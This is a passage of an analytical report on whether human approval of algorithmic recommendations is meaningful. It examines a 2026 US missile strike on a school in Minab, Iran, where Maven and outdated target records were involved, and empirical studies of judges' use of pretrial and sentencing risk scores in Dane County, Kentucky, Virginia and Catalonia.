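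An officer who sees a warning that the information is old can conclude that agreement between the folder and the map is weak evidence and that somebody should get a new picture, although the warning can't reveal that the building is a school. If the officers never saw a warning, their approval was nominal on this point because everything in front of them would have looked the same had the building still been a barracks. If they saw one and went ahead, it was nominal because they chose not to look, even though the warning gave them an easy way to make the approval a real decision.

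The commanders may have had a partial excuse if so many targets carried warnings that the warnings didn't help them decide which ones to check. But they probably had time for at least a crude check of all of them. If looking at a recent image and searching the internet took ten minutes per target, which is a guess, 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. The senators point out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. A full intelligence review takes far longer than ten minutes, but a quick search could have found this school because it was on the internet.

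Civilian-harm specialists are supposed to ask different questions, starting with who lives, works or studies at a site. Bloomberg reported that they did not assess the school before the strike, and linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. Targeting staff had been scarce for longer. Shanahan said that the field withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. Staff losses like these are easy to miss in a chart of the approval process, because every formal step can remain after the people who supplied new information have left.

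### What part the software played

Early reports mostly suggested that AI was not to blame. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The Washington Post's report, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reprinted, attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and build the lists. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at the images or a simple search could have prevented it.

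That argument is sound about the software's abilities, but the software could have caught the error only if someone had directed it to check. Maven could apparently have compared images of the school, but none of these accounts describes anyone using it to do so.

Bloomberg's September investigation attributed a larger role to the software. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told its reporters that Maven had recommended the site, among others, for attack on the first day. They also said that some Central Command personnel trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human decision, and did not report that it ordered or carried out the attack.

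The March and September accounts are compatible. People let the record go out of date, Maven passed the error on as a recommendation, and some officers may then have trusted the recommendation more than they would have trusted an old database entry. The headline of Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) is overstated. The article also lists flawed intelligence, old images and staff cuts, and the Pentagon has published no findings that assign blame.

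Claude's role is also uncertain. According to The Decoder, Claude was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The officials who spoke to The New York Times said Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The disagreement may be partly about wording, since a model that summarises files and ranks existing entries could be said to suggest targets without having discovered any.

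It is harder to know whether the military would have hit the school without Maven. The site was on the target list because of human decisions, and the base next door was an obvious target in a war against Iran's navy. But if planners could have processed only a tenth as many targets on the first day, they might have left a minor base in Minab until someone had looked at it again. So Maven could have contributed to the strike by letting planners process more targets, even if every recommendation accurately reflected the records.

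David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said on 23 October that AI had helped with targeting at Minab but that he believed a human made the final decision. This was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, has expressed similar confidence that there is a human in the loop during strikes. Petraeus is very probably right, and there is little dispute on this point, but it would be true even if a commander had approved the site because an old entry called it a naval base.

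### The unpublished inquiry and the UN report

The military's usual assessment of a strike has three stages. At Minab, analysts finished the first two within a week, and the results pointed to American responsibility. In the third, the Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews all the relevant images and intelligence. Nobody had ordered that review by early July, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike. One source said the Pentagon was "in damage control". An official replied that a separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time.

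That investigation began in March. Michigan Public (2026) reported that it would include interviews with everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. A general from outside Central Command reportedly submitted the findings in April, and Central Command then kept them. An unnamed US official blamed the delay on failures that went back years and needed further examination. Meanwhile, Central Command restricted the interviews to a handful of officers, although the lessons could have helped commanders who were still choosing targets.

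Members of Congress have asked repeatedly for the results. The 25 senators wanted the complete report by 20 July, and Kaine asked what procedures exist for an analyst to raise a concern about a target and for others to act on it. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections of 3 November, even though it had been nearly finished for months. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a release date. Trump has said he does not think there can be a conclusive report.

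The United States has not officially accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, came closest in May, when he testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The physical evidence points strongly to the United States, since investigators identified the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile and no other country in the war is known to fire them.

The UN mission published its own findings on 17 September. It concluded that the US had targeted the school building itself, and rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the base had hit it by accident, as Anzalone reports in *UN Report* (2026). The mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, as Shalev reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). Anzalone and Shalev both quote the mission as finding reasonable grounds to believe that the US had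 launched an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime. EconoTimes quotes a different charge, "making a civilian object the object of an attack".

Anzalone describes the targeting as intentional, but someone can aim at a building on purpose while believing it is a barracks, and the reports of outdated records suggest that this happened. Although such a mistake may matter a great deal for criminal guilt, it matters less for the question of human approval, because the people who approved the strike still failed to catch the error.

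The Pentagon's report, if published, could settle several open questions: whether anyone vetted the site, who saw the warnings, and whether the officer who approved the target had access to anything beyond the database entry.

### Which changes would give an approver new facts

Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more open-source intelligence and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

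Members of the U.S. House of Representatives have proposed a different remedy, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, which would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of autonomous or AI-enabled weapons. For the first five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*. The bill would exempt missile defence.

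| Measure | Does it bring in new facts? | Likely effect at Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Software looks for inconsistencies in the target database | No | Little, because the entry was consistent and wrong |
| Software also searches other intelligence tools | Yes | Could have found the 2019 note |
| Analysts use maps, listings and other open sources | Yes | Could have found the school |
| Staff refresh targets before a strike | Yes, if they obtain new images | Could have revealed the wall and the entrance |
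| A non-AI source confirms the target | Only if it does not rest on the same record | None if the old database entry counted |
| The law requires human approval | No | None, since a human apparently approved the strike |

A commander could have followed the bill's verification rule and still missed the error. People filled the target database by hand, so the entry that listed the school as a naval facility was a non-AI source, and a check of Maven's recommendation against it could have found that the two agreed. The rule also might not have applied, because the Pentagon could argue that analysts had generated the target years earlier and that Maven only recommended it.

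The rule would do more against software that infers targets from patterns in data, such as Lavender, because it can make errors that an informant or a recorded conversation would reveal. For old records, a better rule would require a source independent of the original entry, whether or not AI is involved. A model that examines yesterday's satellite photo can supply new facts, which even an experienced officer cannot do by rereading a seven-year-old description.

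This counts in favour of Central Command's approach, particularly its use of open sources. Public maps also go out of date, and an enemy could label a barracks as a school, but even a false label would at least give somebody a reason to check the site.

A more serious problem is that Maven still cannot correct outdated entries in the authoritative databases. If the software detects a school at a site listed as a naval base and the correction stays in Maven, people who use the database elsewhere will still see a naval base. The analyst's 2019 note failed for much the same reason. There has to be a way to correct every confirmed error in the authoritative databases, and someone has to be responsible for submitting the corrections.

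Extra warnings also help only if officers respond to them. At the false-alarm rate in the earlier example, 13,000 targets would produce about 650 false warnings, and commanders in a hurry have reportedly ignored true ones. The military could block a strike on a flagged target until a named person has cleared it using a source other than the database. That would slow the first day of a war, when commanders most want speed, but strikes on most fixed sites could wait a few hours.

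### The bills and the September hearing

Representative Don Beyer introduced the House bill on 16 July with bipartisan support, and the House referred it to its Armed Services Committee. The bill's sponsors want the law to guarantee human judgement in decisions about lethal force, according to *Barrett, Beyer, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Require Human Oversight* (Office of Rep. Tom Barrett, 2026). *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) welcomes the aim but objects that the answer "cannot be reduced to who clicks last". The bill does go somewhat further than that, as it would require the Pentagon to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. This would make it harder to spread the blame across a process.

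Axios considers the annual defence policy bill the most likely vehicle for any limits on military AI. The Senate committee's version for 2027 contains rules on AI and autonomous weapons, while the House committee's version is more limited. In the summer, both versions' prospects in Congress were still uncertain, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Senate draft would also require the Pentagon to assess how using AI affects essential military skills, which is relevant to whether officers will still be able to recognise a bad target folder.

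Senator Adam Schiff introduced a separate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, on 8 June. It would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Those terms may not cover software that only recommends targets, which also seems to fall outside the existing directive.

On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses for its hearing that day, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two smaller institutes. The invitation covered decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons, which is the right scope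 for Minab because the weapon there apparently flew where people had sent it.

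## Agreement and influence: do judges follow risk scores?

Courts decide thousands of similar cases, so researchers can measure a risk score's influence by showing it to a judge in some cases, withholding it in others, and comparing the orders. Many accounts of risk assessment report only how often judges agree with the score. That rate is easier to collect but is a poor guide to influence. Military targeting is harder to study because researchers can't rerun the first day of the Iran campaign without Maven to see which targets commanders would have approved.

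### Agreement by chance

Suppose a tool advises release for 80 of every 100 defendants, and a judge who never reads its reports releases 75. If her decisions have nothing to do with the advice, she releases 75% of the 80, which is 60 people, and detains 25% of the other 20, which is 5. She has agreed with the tool in 65 cases without knowing what it advised. If the tool advises release for a share $p$ of defendants and the judge releases a share $q$, the agreement to expect by chance is

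$$A_{\text{chance}} = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

Chance agreement rises as release becomes routine. If both shares were 95%, the judge would match the tool 90.5% of the time.

Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_{\text{chance}}}{1 - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

Kappa doesn't measure influence either. A judge who dislikes releasing people with pending charges will tend to detain the same defendants as a tool that counts pending charges, whether or not she has read the report. Influence can also be strong when agreement is low. If a tool advises release for everyone in a group, and this leads the judge to release 45% of them instead of 30%, the advice has increased releases by half, even though she still rejects it most of the time.

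### The Dane County trial

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe what they believe is the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. It ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A court clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. Staff calculated the PSA for every defendant but gave the report to the judge only if the case number was even. Only the clerk knew which number would come next, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group.

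The report contained the three PSA scores, a recommendation, and the defendant's age and criminal history, on which they were based. The judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest whether or not the report was provided. The defence sometimes described the defendant's job and family, and the prosecutor sometimes added details. The judge mainly chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go home on a written promise to return.

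The published analyses cover 1,891 cases from the first year, counting only each defendant's first case. The judge gave a signature bond in 705 of the 943 cases without a report and in 705 of the 948 cases with one. Imai and colleagues conclude that the PSA had little overall effect on decisions.

These totals hide some movement. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared each order with the recommendation, including the recommendations that the judge never saw. Their counts give the following rates:

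| | Report withheld | Report shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge gave a signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Judge's order matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Agreement to expect by chance | 56.7% | 57.1% |
| Kappa | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Cash bail when the tool advised cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail when the tool advised a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |

The judge's decisions matched the advice 69.9% of the time when the judge had not seen it. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the data are consistent with a true effect of about 2 to 10 points. At the 5.6-point estimate, more than nine-tenths of the agreement would have occurred without the judge seeing the advice.

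The report made the judge more likely to demand cash when the tool advised cash, and apparently less likely to do so when it advised a signature bond. These shifts roughly cancelled out, so the number of signature bonds stayed about the same, even though the report probably changed whether some defendants had to post cash.

The 5.6 points may understate the report's influence. The same judge decided cases with and without PSA reports, and someone who reads hundreds of them can learn what raises a score and apply it to defendants who have no report. This is a realistic worry because people in the experiments on inherited bias kept making an AI's errors after the researchers took the AI away. The trial also cannot show which part of the report mattered, because the judge received the scores, the advice and a neatly organized criminal history together.

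Ben-Michael and colleagues then asked whether the report made the orders more accurate. They count an order as wrong if the judge gives a signature bond to someone who goes on to miss court or commit a new crime, or demands cash from someone who would have complied on a signature bond. The second kind of error is invisible in any single case, but random assignment gets around this. Within each group,

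$$P(\text{cash bail, would comply}) = P(\text{would comply}) - P(\text{signature bond, complies})$$

The first term on the right is unknown, but it should be the same in both groups apart from chance. Subtracting one group from the other therefore removes it and leaves only terms the researchers can observe.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the error rate. In Imai and colleagues' raw counts, the error rate with the report was 1.7 points lower for new crimes and 0.8 points higher for missed court dates. Before any statistical adjustment, the margin of error is about seven points either way. A large improvement therefore looks unlikely, but the data are consistent with either a modest improvement or a modest harm. The data are also interim, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present their results to illustrate a method, not as the final analysis of the trial.

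### Kentucky's 2011 reform

Most courts introduce a risk forecast and the advice based on it at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which one changes a judge's mind. In Kentucky, judges could hear the forecast before any advice was introduced. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, uses this to separate their effects.

Kentucky scored each defendant from 0 to 24 points on its own checklist. A pretrial officer phoned a judge within 24 hours of booking and described the case, and the judge set bail within a few minutes. The officer could tell the judge whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more), but did not give the points. From 8 June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk, and the scoring did not change. A judge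 could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason, and "flight risk" was enough.

McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reproduces the checklist. A defendant with another case pending (7 points), a misdemeanour conviction (2), a history of drug abuse (2) and an earlier failure to appear on a misdemeanour charge (2) would have 13 points, and the law recommended releasing him without money bail. If he also could not show a sufficient means of support, he would have 14 points and the law made no recommendation.

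The legislature was asking judges to release far more defendants without money bail. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants this way. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching the judges' existing practice would have covered scores below 4 instead of below 14. The advice therefore reflected the legislature's view of how many people judges should release, and added no facts about any defendant.

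Albright studied about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. After the law took effect, release without money bail rose by about 15 points among low- and moderate-risk defendants, from 31%, with no similar rise among high-risk ones. But the law had also obliged judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the rise could be due to the forecast. Albright separates the two by comparing people with almost the same score:

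1. After the law, defendants just below the high-risk line were 12.7 points more likely to get release without money bail than those just above it.
2. Before the law, the gap was already 6.5 points. Judges may have reacted to the word "high", and people just above the line were also more likely to have a felony conviction.
3. Subtracting one gap from the other leaves 6.2 points, which is the most that the advice could account for at this line.
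4. At the line between low and moderate risk, where the advice was the same on both sides, the gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. Albright infers that judges had been using the risk level in about 80% of cases before they had to.
5. Allowing for the other 20% puts the effect of the advice between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Only 16% of people just above the high-risk line got release without money bail, so this is an increase of about 30% to 40%.

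The pre-reform estimates are noisy because they cover less than three months, but the fourth step suggests that the label also influences judges. Two defendants with 5 and 6 points might differ only in whether they could show a means of support, yet the one whom the officer described as "moderate" was about 8 to 10 percentage points less likely to be released without paying. Judges who knew the points seem unlikely to have given a single point so much weight.

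The clearest evidence about advice comes from defendants charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges had little need of a checklist to see that these defendants were low risk, and before the law they were already releasing 66% of them without money bail. After the law, that share rose by about 15 percentage points. Judges can't have learned much about these defendants from the advice, so it must have changed something other than their forecasts.

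### Advice as cover for leniency

Albright's explanation is that the advice gave judges somebody to share the blame with. A judge who demands money seldom looks wrong, whereas one who releases someone without money looks very wrong if that person commits a crime. In Albright's model, a judge demands money bail when

$$P(\text{jail}) \times \text{cost of jailing} \;<\; P(\text{misconduct}) \times \text{blame for release}$$

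If advice only conveyed information, it would change only the judge's estimate of misconduct, and judges who already knew the risk level would not have changed their orders. If advice reduces the blame for leniency, judges should become more lenient wherever the advice applies, including in the easiest cases. The data fit the second prediction, because release without money bail rose by 10 to 20 points at every score from 0 to 13. Albright told McKay that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

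Some anecdotes point the same way. According to a news report that Albright cites, New York judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for removal partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. Judges could therefore be afraid to release someone against advice to detain, just as they can use advice to release as protection from blame.

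Other motives would produce the same numbers. Some judges may have obeyed the legislature, and others may have wanted to avoid the small burden of giving a reason. Albright says only that the results are consistent with the blame theory, and that limited claim seems about right.

The judge's motive affects whether the approval is a decision. If a judge already thought a defendant was safe to release, but releases him only once someone else will share the blame, the advice has freed the judge to act on her own view. But a judge who thinks a defendant is dangerous and releases him because the legislature will take the blame is no longer deciding. Albright's data contain the judges' orders but not their beliefs, so they cannot show how common each case was.

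### How much of the change lasted

The reform changed bail orders more than it changed who was in jail. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the advice. Many defendants who had to post money before the reform could presumably pay, so they would have been released anyway. An order without money bail matters a great deal to those who can't pay, such as Keith White, a Kentucky man who, according to McKay, spent 83 days in jail before his trial in 2018 because he could not pay $7,500.

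Megan Stevenson, the legal scholar who first studied the reform, found that its effect on bail-setting faded as judges returned to their old habits. Learned carelessness would have produced the opposite trend, with judges following the advice more often over time. Albright's data end two years after the law took effect, so they cover only the early part of this decline. The American Constitution Society reports that the median Kentucky judge releases 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, which means overruling the advice about two-thirds of the time. That release rate is not far above the 32% from before the reform, although the two figures may come from different samples.

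Judges outside Kentucky also depart from recommendations often. *Judging Risk*, a law review article, reports that a federal judge found local judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from the pretrial service's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time.

The agreement rate is not a good measure of how much advice influences judges. Kentucky's judges rejected the advice more often than they followed it, but it still changed their orders by between 5 and 15 points, depending on the group. The judge in Dane County agreed with the PSA three times out of four, and it changed that judge's orders by about 6 points.

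### Pooled studies and laboratory experiments

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise a 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues, which pooled 22 observational studies of what happened when courts and corrections agencies used risk assessment. The odds of incarceration and reoffending were both lower with the tools (odds ratios of 0.63 and 0.85). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small. But if a court had been jailing 40% of defendants, an odds ratio of 0.63 would bring this down to about 30%, so about a quarter fewer defendants would be jailed.

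The better reason to discount the result is the quality of the studies. Viljoen and colleagues judged that more than half had a serious risk of bias, and rated the evidence overall as weak. Such bias could have arisen in Kentucky, where the roughly 150-page bill that introduced the bail advice also had police issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. A simple comparison of bail before and after the law would have compared two different groups of defendants, so Albright had to remove the affected offences from the data.

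Laboratory experiments avoid this problem, but their participants are not judges. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, participants changed their prediction in 7% of cases after seeing a tool's advice. This figure is low, but participants who already agreed with the advice had nothing to change. In a 2019 experiment, Green and Chen found that people who saw a tool's recommendations predicted more accurately than people who did not, but less accurately than the tool alone.

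Better predictions need not lead to better decisions. In later laboratory work, Green and Chen found that seeing a score also made people give more weight to risk when deciding whether to release someone. A bail judge is supposed to weigh the chance of a missed court date against other considerations, such as the presumption of innocence and the harm of jailing someone who may lose a job. Showing the judge a number for the risk but none for the harm could shift that balance toward risk, even if the forecast is perfect. An agreement rate would not reveal this shift, because a judge who gives more weight to risk may agree with the tool more often or less often.

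An older study, from 2012, comes nearest to testing whether judges notice errors in a recommendation. Many American courts use sentencing guidelines, which turn facts about the crime and the defendant into a recommended sentence, and officials sometimes get the arithmetic wrong. Albright recounts that Bushway, Owens and Piehl compared cases with and without such mistakes, and found that recommendations that were too high or too low by accident changed the sentences. If judges had caught every mistake, the errors would have had no effect. The guidelines were worksheets, not software, but the result is direct evidence that some judges followed miscalculated recommendations. It also concerns sentencing, where good evidence is scarcer than for bail.

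### RisCanvi in Catalonia's prisons

Catalan officials seem to depart from their risk tool far less often than American judges depart from theirs. Catalan prisons have used the tool, RisCanvi, since 2009. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) describes it as a statistical model that uses 43 facts about a prisoner to rate his risk of reoffending as low, medium or high. Twenty of these facts are fixed, such as the age at which he began committing crimes, and 23 can change, such as his education. Prison staff use the rating in their evaluations, which judges consider when they rule on parole.

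AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that about 750 people worked with the tool every day. Around 100 of them were "validators", who decide whether the risk level fits the information their colleagues entered. Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, said the algorithm's result matches the validators' "in 95% of cases, if not more".

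This level of agreement would be far higher than chance. According to a 2014 official report, RisCanvi gave a medium or high rating to 77% of the prisoners who went on to reoffend and a low rating to 57% of those who did not. A later analysis of the same data found that 82% of these warnings were false. These figures imply that the tool rated nearly half of the prisoners medium or high. Two raters who each divided prisoners that way at random would agree only about half the time.

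But the 95% figure comes from a remark in an interview, not a published count. It also concerns the risk level, not the parole decision. Camps stressed that a low score does not guarantee release and a high one does not prevent it. Nobody has published what the validators would choose without seeing the algorithm's result.

Such high agreement also has an innocent explanation. Unlike the PSA, which counts things like missed court dates that a clerk can look up, RisCanvi depends partly on what psychologists and social workers conclude from interviewing the prisoner. The risk level therefore already contains a good deal of human judgement when it reaches a validator, and a validator who trusts those colleagues has little reason to change it. The Eticas Foundation thinks people seem to accept the algorithm's evaluation by default in most cases. It may well be right, but the agreement rate would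 look the same if the validators checked every file and usually found the level reasonable.

One piece of evidence hints that RisCanvi influences its validators. Carlos Castillo, who has studied the tool for years, writes that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. If experts working alone would often choose a higher risk level, then validators who almost always accept the tool's level are probably adjusting to it. This inference is weak, because the experts in the research may not resemble the validators.

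If the validators follow the tool, the people who set its cut-offs have a great deal of power. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, one of RisCanvi's designers, told Euronews (2024) that those in charge can adjust the points system to release more people or fewer. Kentucky's judges resisted a cut-off that was far from their own practice, but Catalonia's validators might record the ratings from a new cut-off in prisoners' files almost unchanged.

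Staff are supposed to assess every prisoner every six months, but Singh and Castillo found longer gaps for most prisoners, with complete evaluations reliably available only near the end of a sentence. A careful validator could notice that an assessment was old and ask for a new interview. But an external audit in 2024 also found that the tool missed many people who reoffended, and that its rate of false warnings differed significantly between Spanish and foreign prisoners. A validator could not detect these faults from a single file, because they only show up across many prisoners.

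AlgorithmWatch reports that prisoners would find it very difficult to appeal against a RisCanvi score, because judges consider that the prison administration, not the algorithm, makes the decision. If the validators' approval is mostly nominal, it may mainly protect the score from challenge.

The prison service could run a fairly simple trial to test whether validators defer to the result they are shown. Singh and Castillo built a set of models that are about equally accurate but sometimes disagree about the same prisoner. In those cases, the service could choose at random which model's result to show the validator. If validators accepted whichever result they saw, they would be deferring to it. The trial would not subject any prisoner to a much less accurate model than another.

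| Setting | Agreement with the recommendation | Measured influence |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, bail | 75.5% when the judge saw it | 5.6 points more agreement |
| Kentucky, bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants | Roughly 46% in the two years after the reform | About 15 points more release without money bail, partly due to the newly compulsory risk level |
| Catalonia, prisoners' risk levels | 95% or more, according to an official | Unknown |

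### Are the effects really modest?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their 2026 review that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that the evidence does not suggest judges rely on them too much. This counts against the common assumption that judges sign whatever the software proposes. They also cite evidence that a tool's advice influenced sentencing in Virginia less over time. Together with the fading effect in Kentucky, this makes it look less likely that judges, at least American ones, gradually come to approve the advice automatically.

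Dyevre and Shahvaroughi go a little too far in their review when they claim that risk scores have modest effects on judges. They write that judges who received the PSA in Dane County followed it 70% of the time. In the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues publish, the judge agreed with the PSA's advice 70% of the time without seeing it and 75.5% of the time after seeing it. This slip hides the only clear sign in the trial that the PSA changed anything. The review also does not discuss Albright's study, which found a large effect of advice in a much bigger sample. The evidence better supports a modest average effect that is sometimes large when the advice changes who takes the blame.

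The claim about over-reliance rests largely on how often judges override the tools. Overrides show that judges do not accept every recommendation, but not that they reject the wrong ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge that there is little evidence on when overrides make decisions better or worse. For now, the safest reading is that judges do not automatically follow risk scores, and that how often they catch a wrong recommendation is unknown.

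Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also acknowledge that they did not search the literature exhaustively and that nearly all the studies they found are American. An American bail judge who dislikes a score can usually set it aside in a few words. We can't assume that a Catalan prison psychologist can do the same, let alone an intelligence officer whose superiors are demanding more targets.

A judge who ignores the risk score may still be approving the prosecutor's choice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konecni, in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. If judges still commonly do this, a risk score may have little influence because they are already deferring to the prosecutor. The Dane County design could also test this if a court agreed to hear the prosecutor's recommendation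 in only half of its cases.

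## Selective use: when judges set a risk score aside, and for whom

American judges set risk scores aside too often for automatic approval to describe most of their decisions. Whether this is good depends on their reasons. A judge may know something about the defendant that the tool leaves out, or she may have already made up her mind and follow the score only when it matches her view.

Selective use means following a recommendation in some cases and setting it aside in others, for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. It can look the same as justified discretion in court records. The two differ in whether the judge's reason bears on the question she has to decide. This test applies to a tool's advice as well as its forecast. A forecast that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend may be right, while the advice to imprison him is wrong because he is too immature to deserve it.

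Whether a reason passes this test can depend on what the law allows the judge to consider. New York law requires a bail judge to consider what will bring the defendant back to court, whereas a sentencing judge in Virginia may also consider punishment and public safety.

| Reason for departing from the advice | Does it bear on bail in New York? | Does it bear on a sentence in Virginia? |
|---|---|---|
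| A relative will drive the defendant to every hearing | Yes | Hardly |
| The defendant is 19 and immature | Only if it affects whether he returns | Yes |
| The defendant seems dangerous | Officially no, though the statute is not entirely clear | Yes |
| A newspaper might attack the judge | No | No |
| The defendant is Black | No | No |

A judge can also apply a good reason unevenly, for example by treating youth as an excuse mainly when the defendant is white. No single case would reveal this, so researchers compare groups of defendants who received the same score or advice from the tool.

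### Virginia's attempt to keep low-risk offenders out of prison

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, it also aimed to use a risk score to divert 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studies what happened after courts across the state adopted the score in July 2002.

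The score covers people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud who have no violent convictions and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up the points on a worksheet and, if the total is below a cut-off, ticks the box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet. The alternative to prison is probation or a shorter term in jail, and the alternative to jail is probation or another sentence without custody.

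Judges diverted 44% of the people recommended for diversion and 16% of those whose risk scores were too high for a recommendation.

The tick still influenced sentencing. Defendants just above the cut-off resembled those just below it in age, record and offence, but they were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% longer. Yet the overall incarceration rate for these offences did not change. Judges seem to have read a missing tick as advice against diversion, so they became harsher with high scorers as they became more lenient with low scorers. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this shift reduced reoffending.

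Judges in Virginia could easily ignore the tick for low-risk defendants. They must give written reasons for a sentence outside the guidelines, but the tick only widened the range of sentences that counted as inside them. A judge could therefore still send a low-risk defendant to prison for the usual term without giving written reasons.

Prosecutors were probably responsible for some of these departures. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and anecdotally the two sides often agree on the sentence in advance. Only about 70% of the defendants who appeared eligible had a score, partly because the researchers had to define eligibility broadly. Virginia's sentencing commission also told them that staff were less likely to complete the worksheet when a plea deal had already fixed the sentence.

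The advice also lost influence over time. Judges diverted 45% to 50% of low-risk defendants in the early years, but the share gradually fell to between 35% and 40% by 2017. The gap in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the novelty and the training wore off, or that judges tried the tool and did not find it useful. Either way, many judges may have ended up not using the score at all, rather than deferring to it or using it selectively.

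Virginia's judges disagreed about risk assessment from the start, and *Judging Risk* found that they varied widely in how they used it. In a statewide survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, half of the judges always or almost always considered the score, while 38% relied primarily on their own experience. One judge remarked, "I also don't go to psychics".

### Leniency for the young

Age carries a lot of weight in Virginia's score. Being under 30 adds 13 points, whereas five or more earlier spells in adult jail or prison add only 9. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that if judges had always followed the advice, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones. It rose by 4, so judges prevented nearly three-quarters of the increase.

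Judges diverted young defendants 6 to 7 percentage points more often than older ones with the same score and the same guideline sentence. The pattern held for defendants with and without the tick.

Stevenson and Doleac interpret this as mercy, in line with a long tradition of treating the young as less to blame for their crimes. That is plausible, but some judges may also have been responding to shorter criminal records. Being young adds so many points that a 20-year-old with the same score as a 40-year-old will usually have fewer points from other factors, such as criminal record. Comparing people with the same guideline sentence removes some, but perhaps not all, of this difference.

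Judges also diverted women and unemployed people more often than others with the same score. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges worried about separating mothers from their children, and felt more sympathy for people who sold drugs or stole because they were poor. The published version of the study, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), describes the departures from the algorithm's advice as systematic and suggestive of "alternative objectives". It also estimates that strictly following the advice would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people.

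### Black and white defendants with the same score

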